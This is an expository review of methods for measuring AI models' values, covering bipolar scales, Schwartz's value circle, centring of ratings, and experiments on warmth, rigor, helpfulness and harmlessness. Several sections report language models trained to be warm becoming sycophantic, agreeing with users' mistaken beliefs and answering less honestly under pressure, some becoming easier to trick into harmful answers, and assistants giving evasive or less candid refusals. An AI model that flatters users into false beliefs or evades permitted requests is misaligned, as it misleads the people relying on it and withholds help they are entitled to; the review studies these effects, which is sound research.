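If warmth, tact and rigor all correlate with one another at −0.5, a single factor can't explain the correlations. Under a one-factor model, the product of the three correlations would be a square, which can't be negative, but here it is −0.125. The analysis has to add a second factor, which separates tact from warmth and rigor. A researcher might take this as proof that warmth and rigor are separable, even though every reply fell on a single line between them.

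Unfolding models, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced around 1950, are designed for such data. They place both respondents and items on the line, and a respondent becomes less likely to endorse an item as the distance between them grows. If tact lies between warmth and rigor, the model predicts few replies that express warmth and rigor without tact. Finding many would be evidence against placing the three values on one line.

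This is a serious defence of bipolar scales, because finding two factors then does not refute them. It applies best when labels record only the most prominent values in a reply, and less well when they record every value present, however faint. If replies often combine values from opposite ends of the scale, a single bipolar dimension is wrong even under an unfolding model.

### An early factor analysis of model values

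In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) used factor analysis to look for values specific to language models. Their framework, ValueLex, is based on the idea that the values important to a group become single words in its language. Personality psychologists had used the same idea to derive traits from adjectives.

The researchers gave more than 30 models 15 prompts, such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are as follows". They varied the settings that control randomness and counted each combination of model and settings as one respondent, which gave 525 respondents. The answers contained 43,884 words, including 197 distinct value terms. A factor analysis grouped terms that tended to appear together, and eigenvalues determined the number of groups. The researchers then regrouped the terms by similarity of meaning and had GPT-4 name the resulting groups.

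The three resulting dimensions were Competence (accuracy, efficiency), Character (empathy, kindness) and Integrity (fairness, transparency). Biedma and colleagues write that these do not inherently conflict, unlike the values in Schwartz's theory, where personal achievement can compete with benevolence.

The procedure gives only weak support for that claim. Grouping words by meaning assigns each word to one cluster, and a cluster has no negative end, so this method can't produce contrasts. PCA tends to produce them, so neither result alone shows whether two values conflict. Correlations between the three dimensions would help, but the main text reports none. The 525 respondents also included about 17 versions of each model on average, and versions of one model are likely to give similar lists, so the effective sample is closer to 30 than to 525.

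Models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions gave a different result. Their 183 respondents produced 564 distinct terms, which fell into four groups resembling Schwartz's two pairs of opposites: change versus conservation and transcendence versus enhancement. Biedma and colleagues conclude that models absorb human values from their training text and that later training replaces those values with more specialised ones. This is plausible, since fine-tuned models seem to have learned a short list of approved words. But GPT-4's training text probably covered Schwartz's theory, and some of the resemblance may come from the names it gave the groups.

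Biedma and colleagues also scored the models on each dimension separately. The models completed 50 sentences, such as "My greatest worry is", and GPT-4 rated each completion from 0 (conflicts with the value) through 3 (neutral) to 6 (supports it). Larger models scored higher on Competence and slightly lower on the other dimensions, which the researchers describe as a possible trade-off. This is consistent with their view that the dimensions don't inherently conflict, because larger models may also differ from smaller ones in training. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether making a given model more competent would make it less kind.

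## Arranging values around a circle

The two pairs of opposites that Biedma and colleagues saw in models without fine-tuning come from Schwartz's theory of human values. The theory arranges values around a circle, so each value has neighbours and values at right angles to it as well as an opposite. This describes the relationships between values in more detail than two bipolar scales do. But researchers usually correct the ratings before analysing them, and this correction heavily affects how opposed the values on opposite sides of the circle look.

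### Ten values in order

Shalom Schwartz published the theory in 1992. It arranges ten values around a circle in this order: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and nature), benevolence (care for people one is close to), tradition, conformity and security, which is next to power.

The order reflects which goals a person can pursue together. Moving abroad to start a business serves both stimulation and self-direction, but it is hard to combine with keeping up family customs. Most of the ten values fall into four groups, which form two contrasts:

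| One side | Opposite side |
|---|---|
| **Openness to change:** self-direction, stimulation | **Conservation:** tradition, conformity, security |
| **Self-transcendence:** universalism, benevolence | **Self-enhancement:** achievement, power |

Hedonism has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience both of these conflicts, and that conflicts between specific values, such as power and universalism, are nearly universal.

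The theory treats values as a continuum that researchers can divide wherever it suits them, so using ten values is a matter of convenience. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) proposed a refined version with 19 narrower values. For example, they split universalism into concern for others, concern for nature and tolerance. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018) explain in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* that the theory fixes only the order of the values, not the distances between them.

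### From correlations to a circle

Researchers usually test the circular arrangement with multidimensional scaling (MDS). Many people rate how important each value is to them, and researchers correlate every pair of values. A program then places one point per value on a flat surface, with more highly correlated values closer together. MDS doesn't force the points into a circle, so a circle with the values in the predicted order is evidence for the theory.

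Distances in the picture show only which correlations are higher than others. Rudnev and his co-authors warn that two distant points may still correlate positively, and two close ones negatively. In *Relations between values vary with economic development*, Rudnev calls it a common misconception that compatible values must correlate positively.

Michael Browne's circumplex model, from 1992, predicts the correlations themselves. If θ is the angle between two values on the circle, then

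correlation = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ cos 2θ + …

The weights β can't be negative and add up to 1. The full model also gives each value a communality, which says how much of its score belongs to the circle and how much is specific to that value or is random error. Leaving that aside, suppose β₀ is 0.6 and β₁ is 0.4:

correlation = 0.6 + 0.4 cos θ

This gives correlations of 1 at 0°, 0.6 at 90° and 0.2 at 180°, so two values can be directly opposite on the circle and still be positively correlated. The circle of feelings in affect research was the special case in which β₀ is 0, so opposite feelings had to correlate at −1.

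The same model can be written for one respondent's rating of a value at position θ:

rating = √0.6 g + √0.4 (x cos θ + y sin θ)

Here g, x and y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The coordinates x and y represent which part of the circle the respondent favours. The level g raises or lowers every rating equally, which is why opposite values can correlate positively.

MDS doesn't show g. A standard way to turn a correlation r into a distance is √(2(1 − r)). In the example, values 90° apart are at a distance of 0.89 and opposites are at 1.26. If β₀ were 0, those distances would be 1.41 and 2. The ratio is the same, so four evenly spaced values form a square in both cases, and only its size differs. A researcher who sees only the square can't tell whether opposites correlate at +0.2 or −1.

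### Subtracting each person's average

Before analysing the ratings, value researchers commonly subtract each respondent's average rating from all of that person's answers, which they call centring. If the values are evenly spaced, their sines and cosines each add up to zero, so the average rating is √0.6 g. Subtracting it removes g exactly and leaves a correlation of cos θ:

| Angle between two values | 0° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
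|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of raw ratings | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Correlation after centring | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Centring changes the correlation between opposite values from +0.2 to −1, although no respondent has changed an answer. Even if β₀ were 0.95, so that raw ratings of opposites correlated at +0.9, the centred ratings would still correlate at −1. Real data contain noise, so the correlations are less extreme, but the problem remains. Centred ratings can show that people who put universalism above their other values tend to put power below them, but not that people who care more about universalism care less about power.

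Rudnev and his co-authors give two reasons for centring anyway. The first is that people use rating scales differently and most values sound desirable, so it is unrealistic to assume that raw ratings are free of response bias. The second is that attitudes and behaviour depend on the relative importance of values, so relative scores are the ones worth measuring. The first reason is even stronger for language models, because response bias affects their self-ratings so much.

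In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) examined what centring discards. In five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, 76–100% of the correlations between raw scores for the ten values were positive. People's average ratings correlated at 0.978 or higher with the first principal component, which accounted for 27–46% of the variation. Centring therefore removes the largest component in the data.

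Borg and Bardi argue that this component isn't only bias, because someone who rates every value low may really be less guided by values. They compared average ratings with measures of wellbeing in a survey of 54,673 Europeans and concluded that the average can be meaningful. This evidence is suggestive at best, because some of the wellbeing measures relied on people's judgments of statements such as "I am always optimistic about my future". A person who tends to agree with everything would rate the values highly and agree with those statements too.

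Centring can also change conclusions about how values relate to other variables. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis in which valuing power correlated at −0.57 with the personality trait of agreeableness when researchers had centred the ratings, and at −0.25 when they hadn't. Both figures can be correct, because the first concerns how much people value power relative to other values and the second concerns how much they value power itself.

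Asking people to choose between values measures relative importance more directly. Earlier tests of Schwartz's theory had people rate each value independently, and researchers then centred the ratings. In *On the relative importance of personal values*, Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues used paired comparisons instead. These avoid centring, but like any forced choice, they don't measure how important people find the values overall.

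### Do the oppositions hold everywhere?

The largest test of the signs of these correlations is the study by Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, which covers 376 samples from 104 countries and close to half a million people. After centring, they calculated the correlations between the four higher-order values within each sample:

| Pair of values | Place on the circle | Range of correlations |
|---|---|---|
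| Openness to change and conservation | opposite | −0.86 to −0.45 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | opposite | −0.76 to −0.26 |
| Openness to change and self-transcendence; conservation and self-enhancement | adjacent | −0.72 to +0.08 |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | adjacent | −0.36 to +0.60 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | adjacent | −0.45 to +0.55 |

Both pairs of opposites correlated negatively in every sample. The negative sign alone is weak evidence of opposition, because four centred scores must correlate at roughly −0.33 on average even if the values are unrelated. Openness and conservation were more strongly opposed than that in every sample, but self-transcendence and self-enhancement were not, at least in the samples where their correlation was weakest.

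When the researchers repeated the analysis without centring, almost all the correlations were positive, even those between opposing values. The correlations' rank order stayed similar. The human evidence therefore strongly supports the order of values around the circle, but whether opposing values correlate negatively depends on centring.

The adjacent pairs also depart from the theory. On a regular circle, they would all have about the same correlation, but openness to change usually correlated positively with self-enhancement and negatively with self-transcendence. This flattens the circle toward a line with socially focused values at one end and personally focused values at the other. The line described most of the structure in poorer countries, but two dimensions were needed in richer ones. National income explained up to 40% of the differences between samples in these correlations. A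 single bipolar scale can therefore summarize people's priorities adequately in one country but poorly in another.

Correlations across people don't show how any one person's values are organised. The circle predicts that one person's ratings rise and fall in a wave around it, highest near the favourite value and lowest near its opposite. Rudnev and his co-authors cite a study by Gollan and Witte in which more than 70% of European respondents fitted this pattern quite well, though the fit was poorer in southern and eastern Europe. They also cite work by Borg, Bardi and Schwartz that found the pattern in nearly everyone in British, American and Iranian samples.

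A person's ratings can form a wave around the circle even if they reject none of the values. On a six-point scale, someone who rates universalism 6, power 4 and the values between them 5 fits the circle well, and even the 4 is above the midpoint. The pattern within people is good evidence that their priorities are consistent, but they can still care about both values in an opposing pair.

### Models answering as someone else

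If a language model's answers form the same circle, the model's own priorities may be organised like a person's, or it may only have learned which values usually go together.

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, a 57-item questionnaire that measures the 19 refined values. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts, answering all the items in a single conversation each time. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four told the model to answer as a person with a certain name, a certain age and occupation, a short invented biography, or a certain value, such as "obeying all rules and laws", which the researchers call a value anchor.

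They centred the answers, correlated the values across the 300 conversations and drew an MDS map for each combination of model and prompt. They then rotated each map to match the human one as closely as possible and added up the remaining squared distances, so 0 would be a perfect match.

| Prompt | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42–0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
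| Name | 0.12–0.71 |
| Invented biography | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

With a value anchor, every model came fairly close to the human circle. The models rated the anchored value highest and its neighbours nearly as high, and ratings fell toward the far side of the circle in roughly the shape of a sine wave.

That wave is enough to produce the circle. Suppose a model anchored at position φ rates a value at position θ as cos(θ − φ), and the anchors are spread evenly around the circle. Averaging over all the anchors, the covariance between two values is

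average of cos(θ₁ − φ) cos(θ₂ − φ) = ½ cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

Each value has a variance of ½, so the correlation between two values is cos(θ₁ − θ₂), which places the values on a perfect circle. The researchers created the differences between conversations by assigning the anchors, and the models inferred what else a person with that value would care about. This shows impressive knowledge of people and is useful for simulating survey respondents, which was part of the study's purpose. But it describes how the models portray people, not how the models' own priorities vary.

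The circle mostly disappeared under the basic prompt, which comes closer to testing a model's own values. Rozen and colleagues report that the models either hardly varied between conversations or contradicted themselves on questions about the same value. They conclude that a model can't be treated as an individual with coherent priorities. The contradictions support this, but the lack of variation doesn't, because a model that gave the same well-organised answers 300 times would also have no correlations to map.

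Some of the results with names are harder to attribute to the prompt. Gemma 2 9B came within 0.12 of the human map at one setting, although a title and surname don't directly describe anyone's values. The model may associate certain names with certain kinds of people, which would again be role-play, but without the researchers naming the values.

### Five factors from free text

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives values from what models write instead of from their questionnaire answers. (The review by Ye, Jin and colleagues in the first section is a separate paper.) One language model extracted value-laden statements from a large collection of model outputs, and another named the values behind them. The researchers then scored those values in the responses of 33 models, each under 21 value-anchoring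 prompts, for a total of 693 model-prompt combinations.

A principal component analysis produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. Ye and colleagues fitted Browne's model to the correlations between the factors and concluded that they form a circumplex, with risk-taking opposite rule-following.

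Five factors are too few for a demanding test. They have ten correlations among them, and Browne's model with a single cosine term has ten adjustable parameters (four angles, five communalities and one weight), so it could fit many patterns that aren't circular. The opposition between risk-taking and rule-following also comes partly from how the researchers built the factors. "Stability" counts negatively toward risk-taking, so that factor is already partly a bipolar scale.

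The five factors also fit only loosely. Their comparative fit index on held-out data was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect fit and the usual standard is at least 0.90. By this measure, the five factors still describe these models better than Schwartz's four higher-order values, which scored 0.56, or his ten basic values, which scored 0.23.

Because the models answered in free text, this study is better evidence about conduct than a questionnaire would be. The factor scores predicted with 87% accuracy which of two models was safer, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four groups, though the margins of error overlap. However, the prediction used the five scores separately, so it supports the factors but not their arrangement in a circle. Each model answered under 21 different anchors, so much of the variation probably comes from the assigned values, as it did for Rozen and colleagues.

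The social responsibility and rationality factors, which are fairly close to warmth and rigor, correlated positively. Empathy is among the strongest components of social responsibility, and rationality consists of objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic and neutrality. A halo effect could explain the correlation, and warmth and rigor could still conflict within one model's replies. But the result doesn't support placing them at opposite ends of a line when comparing models.

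### Circles in the wording and inside the model

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, found the circle without asking anyone to answer the questionnaire. They gave its 57 items to models that convert text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. They treated each position in the lists as one respondent and the numbers at that position as that respondent's ratings.

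Raw embeddings rarely produce negative correlations, because all the items share features such as grammar and the phrase "It is important to". Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average embedding of the 57 items from each one, and negative correlations appeared. If each position in the embedding is treated as a respondent, this is the same as subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings.

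The best embedding model came close to the human results. Across the 171 pairs of values, its correlations explained 55% of the variation in the human correlations. After rotation, the two dimensions of its MDS map had similarities of 0.88 and 0.82 with those of the human map, where 1 means identical.

A circle in a model's questionnaire answers isn't enough to show that the model has priorities. An embedding of a question has none, and the model could produce the circle from the meaning of the items alone. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire is public and may have been in the training data. Memorised text would be another source of a circle that isn't evidence about conduct. The human circle may come from more than wording. People write about goals in ways that reflect how they pursue them, so the meanings of value words may have taken some of their structure from human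 behaviour.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* looked for the circle in the internal activity of three small models. For each of Schwartz's ten values, the researchers took the average activity during replies that expressed the value and subtracted the average during replies that didn't, which gave a direction inside the model associated with that value. They computed one direction from replies where the model was instructed to prioritise the value and another from replies without that instruction, then kept the part the two had in common.

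They then compared the arrangement of the ten directions with Schwartz's circle. An R² of 1 would be a perfect match:

| | Four higher-order groups | Same test, random directions | Ten values | Same test, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the four groups, R² was 0.6–0.7, but random directions also reached more than 0.5. The comparison rotates and rescales the points to get the best match, which can raise R² substantially when there are only four points. The confidence intervals for real and random directions overlapped in all three models. For the ten values, all three models did better than when the researchers shuffled the value labels, but only Qwen2.5-7B clearly did better than random directions.

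These directions come from the models' own replies, so they are closer to conduct than embeddings of survey questions are. But replies about benevolence and universalism share much vocabulary, which could bring their directions together whatever the model prioritises. The arrangement is weak evidence of a circle in one of the three models, and it doesn't show whether the model's priorities or the values' meanings produced it.

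### Sorting 140 statements

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had people and models put the same moral statements in order of priority. They used Q methodology, in which each respondent sorts statements into columns of fixed size. Here, 140 statements went into nine columns, from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest):

| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
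|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The fixed columns constrain scores more than centring does. They give every respondent an average of 0, and someone who agrees with all 140 statements must still put 56 of them below the middle. They also give every respondent the same spread of scores, which hides the difference between strong priorities and slight ones.

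The fixed total also lowers correlations, as in other forced choices. The effect is negligible between single statements. But if the statements were split into four equally large groups, one for each higher-order value, the groups' average scores would have to correlate at about −0.33 on average.

Thirty-five people completed the sort. Twelve models ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperature settings, which control randomness, and a program assigned the ranks to columns. The researchers reduced the human sorts to three shared viewpoints, named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability, and compared the models with the relations between statements in these viewpoints. Schwartz's theory guided the choice of statements, but this comparison tests the models' similarity to the 35 people, not directly to Schwartz's circle.

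The similarity was low on two measures that would both be 1 for identical structures. The first, computed after rotating a model's arrangement to match the human one, never exceeded 0.37. The second, based on the distances between statements, never exceeded 0.18.

This comparison is flawed, however, because the human structure comes from differences between people's viewpoints, while each model's structure comes from differences between its ten runs at one setting. A model with perfectly firm priorities would fail this test because its rankings wouldn't vary. Two Qwen3 models each gave the same ranking in every run, so the researchers couldn't calculate a structure for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings were nearly identical across runs, so its low scores may mostly reflect small random differences.

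A simpler comparison avoids this problem. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints and kept the highest correlation. The median of these best correlations was only 0.14, which suggests that the models order the statements differently from these people. But when the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its new average ranking correlated with the original at just 0.10 at one temperature and 0.30 at the other. For that model, at least, the sort reflected the wording of the task as much as any stable priorities.

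### What a circle adds to two lines

Two bipolar scales, one for each of Schwartz's contrasts, already give a respondent's position on a plane. The circle adds predictions about the relative size of the 45 correlations among ten values, including that hedonism should be closer to achievement than to tradition. It also gives no special status to the original two contrasts. The line from social to personal focus runs diagonally between them, and researchers who had measured only those two contrasts separately could easily have missed how much this line explains in poorer countries.

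The circle also predicts how values relate to anything else. Under the one-cosine model, the correlation between a value at position θ and some outcome, such as user satisfaction, is

a + b cos(θ − φ)

where φ is the position of the value most closely related to the outcome. Two opposite values at the peak and trough of this wave have correlations of a + b and a − b. On a bipolar scale a is always 0, but on a circle that keeps the overall level, both values can go with more satisfaction. Researchers give up this advantage when they centre the ratings, because with evenly spaced values centring sets a to 0 as well.

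Even with the level included, the simple circle assumes that priorities form a single wave. Suppose a model rates universalism and power 6 and the other eight values 3. If the two are exactly opposite, their effects on the model's position cancel, leaving it at the centre of the circle. A model that rates all ten values 3.6 has the same average and position, although it has no priorities. The cos 2θ term in Browne's formula allows for such a pattern, but a flat map cannot show it. Researchers can detect these cases by reporting how well the wave fits each model's ratings, along with the model's level and position. If models often prioritise two supposedly opposite values together, those values need separate scales.

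## Whether strengthening one value weakens another

Even a well-measured correlation between warmth and rigor doesn't show whether making a model warmer will make it less rigorous, because the correlation may only reflect differences between requests or between models. Researchers can avoid both problems with experiments that strengthen one value, keep the requests the same and measure both values on separate scales.

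They can strengthen a value by training the model on new examples (fine-tuning), by adding an instruction to the prompt, or by steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it writes. Suppose one of these raises a model's warmth from 3 to 5. Its rigor, which was 4, could then fall, stay the same or rise:

| Rigor afterwards | Warmth − rigor | Does a bipolar scale fit? |
|---|---|---|
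| 2 | from −1 to 3 | Yes, one value fell as much as the other rose |
| 4 | from −1 to 1 | No, it records a loss of rigor that didn't happen |
| 5 | from −1 to 0 | No, it records a loss when rigor improved |

The difference score moves toward warmth in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of steering in long conversations, scores the difference between two values and acknowledges this limitation. Anthropic suggests testing whether it can steer Claude's values by looking for the expected shift on its axes. The Warmth vs. Rigor axis could show a shift toward warmth even if rigor had also risen.

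Suppose an experiment raises a model's warmth and measures whether its rigor changes. A fall in rigor would show only that this method of raising warmth lowers rigor, since another method might not. But if rigor holds steady, that one experiment is enough to show that warmth and rigor aren't opposite ends of one scale, provided that warmth really rose and the test could have detected a loss of rigor.

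### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). *Nature* published the paper in 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's beliefs whether or not they are correct.

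Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing the facts. They trained five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then tested the original and warm versions on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories, using questions with known answers.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9). The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 when they said they were sad. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average increase for any of the four tasks.

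Several controls make a general loss of ability unlikely. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The most informative control used the same conversations with replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Three models trained on these replies did about as well as the original models or better, with changes in error rates ranging from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. According to the 2025 version, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes that GPT-4o introduced in the warm replies would probably have carried over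 to the cold ones, so those mistakes are unlikely to explain the warm models' errors.

The bipolar view predicts that reducing warmth should increase accuracy, which the cold models also test. Llama 70B did improve, but Qwen 32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy. This is some evidence against warmth and accuracy being exact opposites, though models that were already fairly cool may have had little warmth to lose.

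The main difficulty is how the training defined warmth. The rewriting instructions asked for empathy and a casual, friendly tone, but also for "acknowledging and validating" users' feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may learn to validate beliefs too. Ibrahim and colleagues expected something like this, because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other, and models learn from what people write. They don't claim that every way of making a model warmer would have the same drawback.

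### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control that the earlier study lacked. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the replies left as they were and once with warm rewrites. Averaging their results for the three models gives:

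| | Accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medicine | Empathy score on counselling questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.7% | 3.66 |
| Trained on the original replies | 59.3% | 3.16 |
| Trained on the warm rewrites | 59.8% | 4.26 |

Training on these conversations lowered accuracy by about six points, with or without the warmth. The warm models scored 1.1 points higher on empathy than the neutrally trained ones and were no less accurate, which is hard to reconcile with warmth and accuracy being opposite ends of a single scale. Individual results varied around the average. On trivia, for instance, warm training did worse than neutral training for two models and much better for the third.

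These results don't explain away the earlier study's findings, because its cold models trained on similar conversations and lost little accuracy. The two teams also measured accuracy differently, with Ibrahim and colleagues collecting free-text answers and Shi and colleagues using multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) avoid multiple choice for their main tests because warmth training makes models worse at following the answer format.

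The studies also differ in how well they could detect an increase in sycophancy. On the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used, the models resisted the user's opinion only 4–6% of the time before training, so their scores had almost no room to fall after warmth training. It is still possible that warmth training reduces models' knowledge only slightly but makes them more willing to go along with a mistaken user.

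A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives this some support. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, all with warm replies. Accuracy hardly changed on most tasks, but honesty fell in all three models, from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it otherwise states. In every case, models were more honest when the tone of the training replies depended on the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support, than when all the replies were warm.

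However, that experiment had no neutrally trained models for comparison. In the first experiment, the warm models were slightly to considerably more honest than the neutrally trained ones. So whether teaching warmth lowers honesty seems to depend on the training examples used.

Prompts gave similarly mixed results. An instruction to be warm in every reply lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. Telling the model to be warm on emotional matters and direct on factual ones produced the best trivia score of the eight prompts tested, although it was sometimes too direct on counselling questions. For Llama 8B, the instruction to be warm raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the detailed prompt helped the model reason. If so, the gain is weak evidence about the effect of warmth, and a fair comparison would need an equally detailed prompt without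 the instruction to be warm.

### Warm disagreement

If warmth training is harmful because its examples combine warmth with agreement, examples of warm disagreement should reduce the harm. Cheung and Yang tested this prediction for safety on four models. They rewrote the users' messages so that they sounded blunt and sceptical, and the replies so that they sounded warm and calming. The resulting models scored higher on warmth than the originals and were less likely to comply with harmful requests. Ordinary warmth training, by contrast, made two of the four models easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

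Rewriting only the users' messages also improved safety but didn't make the models warmer. The gains in safety and warmth therefore came from partly different changes to the data, as one would expect if the two values are separable. The method did modestly lower knowledge scores.

The study's own example of a warm refusal shows another possible loss, in candour. Asked how to torture someone, the model apologises and says it isn't sure what the user means, which is warm and harmless but not very candid. A study that measures two values can easily miss such a loss in a third.

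Researchers also need a measure that doesn't count warmth as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) provides 50 pairs of replies for checking this. The replies in each pair share the same warm opening and reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion that the facts support and the other sides with the user. A good measure of sycophancy should separate the two, and a measure of warmth should score them about equally.

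### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers have studied the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness for longer. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on people's preferences for both and wrote that the two are often in opposition. An assistant can avoid harm by giving evasive answers, but those answers are unhelpful.

Part of that opposition came from safety training, in which developers mostly taught models to refuse unsafe requests and comply with the rest. For a borderline request, this works like a forced choice, because refusing sacrifices helpfulness and complying risks harm. For example, a chemistry question might have both legitimate and dangerous uses, but a partial answer wasn't an option.

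OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gave models options besides complying fully or refusing, by judging the reply instead of the request. The training penalised unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewarded help, including indirect help such as a safe alternative. Models trained this way were substantially more helpful. They were also safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and their remaining failures were less severe. One comparison was between GPT-5 and the older o3, which differ in many other ways, but OpenAI also reports gains in controlled experiments.

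However, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when both are taught to one reward model, a model that scores a language model's replies during training. But reward models trained only on harmlessness did better than those trained only on helpfulness on the helpfulness tests that penalise replies that look useful but are misleading or poor. This would not happen if the two values were exact opposites.

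The strongest evidence for a trade-off comes from models that act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found a negative correlation between safety and helpfulness across all the training set-ups (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once only moved the model to another point on the same downward line.

Yet some of the models that supplied the training examples scored highly on both. They used the tools to gather information, then offered the user clear options before taking any action. The downward line therefore reflected the results of this training rather than a limit on what agents can do.

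### Trade-offs at the limit of a method

Engineers describe such limits with a Pareto frontier, the set of results where improving one quality requires giving up some of another. Suppose a training method can produce any model whose helpfulness h and harmlessness s satisfy

h² + s² ≤ 25

A model at (3, 3) is below the limit, since 9 + 9 = 18, and further training could bring it to (3.5, 3.5). A model at (4, 3) is exactly at the limit. Raising its helpfulness to 4.5 would reduce its harmlessness to at most

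√(25 − 4.5²) ≈ 2.2

With a better method, the limit might rise from 25 to 36. A model with a helpfulness of 4.5 could then have a harmlessness of up to 4.0, which is higher than (4, 3) on both qualities.

If helpfulness and harmlessness were true opposites, their scores would follow a stricter rule, such as h + s = 7, for every model and every method. No method could raise both scores, and no model could score badly on both. A frontier rules out only the combinations beyond it, so a poor model can be neither helpful nor harmless.

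Researchers draw a frontier through the models that no other model beats on both qualities, so it slopes downward whether or not the qualities are opposed. Phones have a frontier for camera quality and battery life, though the two aren't opposites. Whether a better method can move the frontier is more informative than its slope.

Two studies suggest that strengthening helpfulness can weaken harmlessness, and vice versa. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with different weights on the two goals. When harmlessness had a high weight, models trained with the paper's new method were slightly less harmless but much more helpful than models trained with other methods. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), a new training method achieved a better trade-off between the two goals than standard training, but only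 when a reward-based selection step chose the best of several replies.

A single line can describe models on one frontier reasonably well, because their position along the curve determines both scores. It fails once the comparison includes models below the frontier. For example, two such models at (3, 3) and (3.5, 3.5) get the same difference score, even though the second scores higher on both values.

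### Steering one value and testing the others

Schwartz's circle predicts that strengthening one value should also strengthen its neighbours and weaken the values across the circle. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Geometry* with 20 values based on Schwartz's theory. They steered models toward one value at a time and measured how often the models chose answers expressing each of the other 19. They report that some steering methods strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones.

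But these falls are relative, because before the analysis the researchers subtracted the average effect of steering toward each value and the average change in each value tested. Suppose steering toward universalism raises benevolence by 8 points, self-direction by 5 and power by 2. Subtracting the average of 5 turns these into +3, 0 and −3, so power seems to fall although it rose. Subtracting averages, known as centring, has the same effect on questionnaire ratings.

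They had a good reason to subtract the averages, because in most of their examples the answer expressing the value supported a proposal and the alternative raised an objection. Steering on such pairs may partly make a model more likely to support proposals in general, which would raise every value at once. The corrected results are decent evidence for the order of values around the circle, but they don't show that strengthening universalism in a model weakens power as a value.

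On one model, Qwen3.5-9B, seven steering methods raised the target value by 5.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Four of them build the steering vector from differences in the model's activity between the two kinds of answers, and these produced the predicted pattern in the other values. The other three adjust the vector until the model gives the desired answers, and these produced almost none of the pattern. Side effects differed even between two methods, one from each group, that both raised the target by about 10 points. Some of the apparent link between two values therefore depends on how researchers strengthen one of them.

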